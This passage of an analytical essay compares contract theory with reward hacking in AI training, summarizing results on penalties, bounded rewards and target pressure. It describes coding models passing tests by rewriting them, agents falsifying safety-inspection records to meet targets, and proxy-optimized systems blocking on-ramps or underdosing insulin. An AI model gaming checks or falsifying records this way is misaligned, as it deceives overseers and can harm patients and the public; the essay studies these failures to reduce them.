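Their theory also gives almost exactly the same prediction about proxy quality. The weight on the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward in the base distribution. This factor is 0.87 when r is 0.5, 0.44 when r is 0.9, and 0.14 when r is 0.99. If a developer uses this weight and the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, true reward must have risen too. But the theorem does not guarantee that such a gain is achievable, and r is hard to estimate without measuring the true reward.

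The other change is that Laidlaw and colleagues penalize an agent for reaching unusual situations as well as for taking unusual actions. Training for chat assistants penalizes unusual replies, but when an agent acts many times in a row, small changes to each action can add up to a very different situation. In one experiment, a system that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin than usual at each step eventually lets their blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range.

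The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base behaviour | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
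| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For the chat assistant, penalizing situations and penalizing replies amount to the same thing.)

This is the best evidence in favour of mild optimization. Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy did great damage in every task. In traffic control, for instance, the system was rewarded for average speed, so it made its cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. With the better penalty, optimizing the same flawed proxy improved on the base behaviour every time.

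The loss of useful performance varied widely between tasks. In traffic control and insulin dosing, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement over the base behaviour that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 percent, and the best penalty of any kind achieved 21 percent. Good policies for that task were probably too different from the base behaviour for any penalty of this sort to allow them.

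The usual KL penalty, which is applied to actions, barely helped in the pandemic and insulin tasks, so a developer cannot assume that any way of weakening optimization will work. The results are also for whichever penalty weight worked best, and a developer who could not measure the true reward would have to guess that weight. A bad guess would matter less with the chi-squared penalty, because true reward stayed high over a wider range of weights.

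### Making extra score worth less

A developer can make each extra point of score worth less than the last, instead of penalizing departures from the starting model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare each reply's score with that of a reference reply from the starting model, then convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 points therefore adds 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 10 adds less than 0.02.

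After Gemma2-2B, a small language model, was trained, another model compared its replies with those of the starting model. The win rates in the table are adjusted for differences in reply length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average length of replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
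| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Bounded comparison with the reference reply | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed because its limits depend on the running average, so they rise with the scores and never really cap them. A buyer who raised the ceiling on a bonus each time the contractor reached it would have the same problem.

The difference between 0.1 and 70.8 percent exaggerates the benefit, though, because it compares the models after a fixed amount of training, and the one trained on the raw score had deteriorated long before then. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best version of the model during training. They also used a very weak KL penalty, and in a separate test a stronger penalty also raised the win rate.

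The main benefit of bounding the reward is that a developer no longer has to stop optimizing at exactly the right moment. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy kept rising after true utility had started to fall, so the decline was not visible from the proxy. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the bounded reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so the developer could use the plateau as a signal to stop. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* also reports that bounding the reward reduces reward hacking when the reward model guides replies as the language model writes them.

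Some of the damage came from the training method more than from an incomplete proxy. The method uses a second network to predict future rewards, and very large rewards made its predictions unstable. When the researchers switched to a method without this network, bounding the reward made less difference. On another model, Qwen3-4B, training on the raw score did not cause a collapse. The procurement argument doesn't apply to this instability, because a high-powered contract doesn't impair a contractor's ability to calculate.

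### When a program can check the answer

The same prediction implies that a developer should optimize hard when the output is easy to check. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula agrees, since the penalty falls to zero when proxy and true reward are perfectly correlated. In three of the four tasks where they trained a system directly on the true reward, it did better than any system trained on the proxy with a penalty. (In the tomato task, staying close to the base behaviour may simply have made learning easier.)

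Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often train them on mathematics and programming because a program can check the results. These checks are more objective than a reward model's score, but narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that a check of the final answer gives the same score to a valid argument and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A coding agent may also be able to pass its tests by changing them.

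Whether this calls for weaker optimization depends on which tasks the system can do honestly. Suppose a coding model solves 20 percent of ordinary tasks and rewrites the tests in one of every 1,000 attempts. A few tasks are impossible to solve honestly, so the model can pass them only by rewriting the tests. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with a KL penalty.

| Optimization strength λ | Ordinary tasks solved honestly | Impossible tasks passed by rewriting the tests |
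|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 96% |

A moderate λ gets most of the honest work and avoids most of the cheating. But removing the impossible tasks, or stopping the model from editing the tests, would be better still, because the developer could then optimize hard without encouraging cheating. This corresponds to Tirole's advice to monitor quality and keep incentives strong.

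Even evaluators can find it hard to separate passing a task from doing it as intended. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust, but they do show that automatic checking can leave a very large gap between the two kinds of success. Because METR did not compare versions of the model trained at different strengths, the figures cannot show that milder training would have reduced the cheating.

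### Setting a target instead of retraining

Researchers can also put pressure on a model without changing its training, by telling it to meet a target. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give an AI agent a performance target and a constraint, and some agents break the constraint to meet the target. For example, an agent might have to clear 95 percent of a backlog of safety inspections by the end of the day, under a rule against recording inspections that nobody has carried out.

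This setup resembles a contract more closely than training does. A target does not change the agent's dispositions, and the principal can raise or remove it overnight. The agent also has to choose between two things it has been told to do, whereas a system trained on a proxy may never have been given any information about what the proxy omits.

The situation differs from the one in procurement theory, however, in that the constraint is explicit. The principal's instructions are therefore not incomplete in the way that Holmström and Milgrom's or Bajari and Tadelis's contracts are, and an agent that falsifies an inspection breaches its instructions. Weak incentives might still reduce such breaches, but so might better enforcement, which is the usual remedy when a contractor breaks a clause that a court can verify.

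It is also unclear why a target affects an agent that has no wage. The agent may take the target as a sign that its user cares more about the number than the rule. It may be imitating how people in its training data behave under pressure. Or earlier training on scores may have left it with a habit of pursuing any measure it is given. These explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions about priorities should correct a misunderstanding of what the user wants, but they might do little about a habit, which training at a lower λ might weaken.

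Su's experiment with promised bonuses is inconclusive because the tasks gave agents little opportunity to succeed by breaking a rule. Also, unlike a target, a bonus only gives an agent a reason to try, without telling it what to achieve.

A better test would vary the target as the Chinese factory experiment varied the bonus. Researchers could give every agent the same task and rule, then set no target for some and targets of 50, 80 or 95 percent for others. A steady rise in violations with the target would be the nearest equivalent to the effect of raising b. Running the same test on versions of one model trained at different values of λ would show whether harder optimization makes an agent more willing to break rules under pressure.
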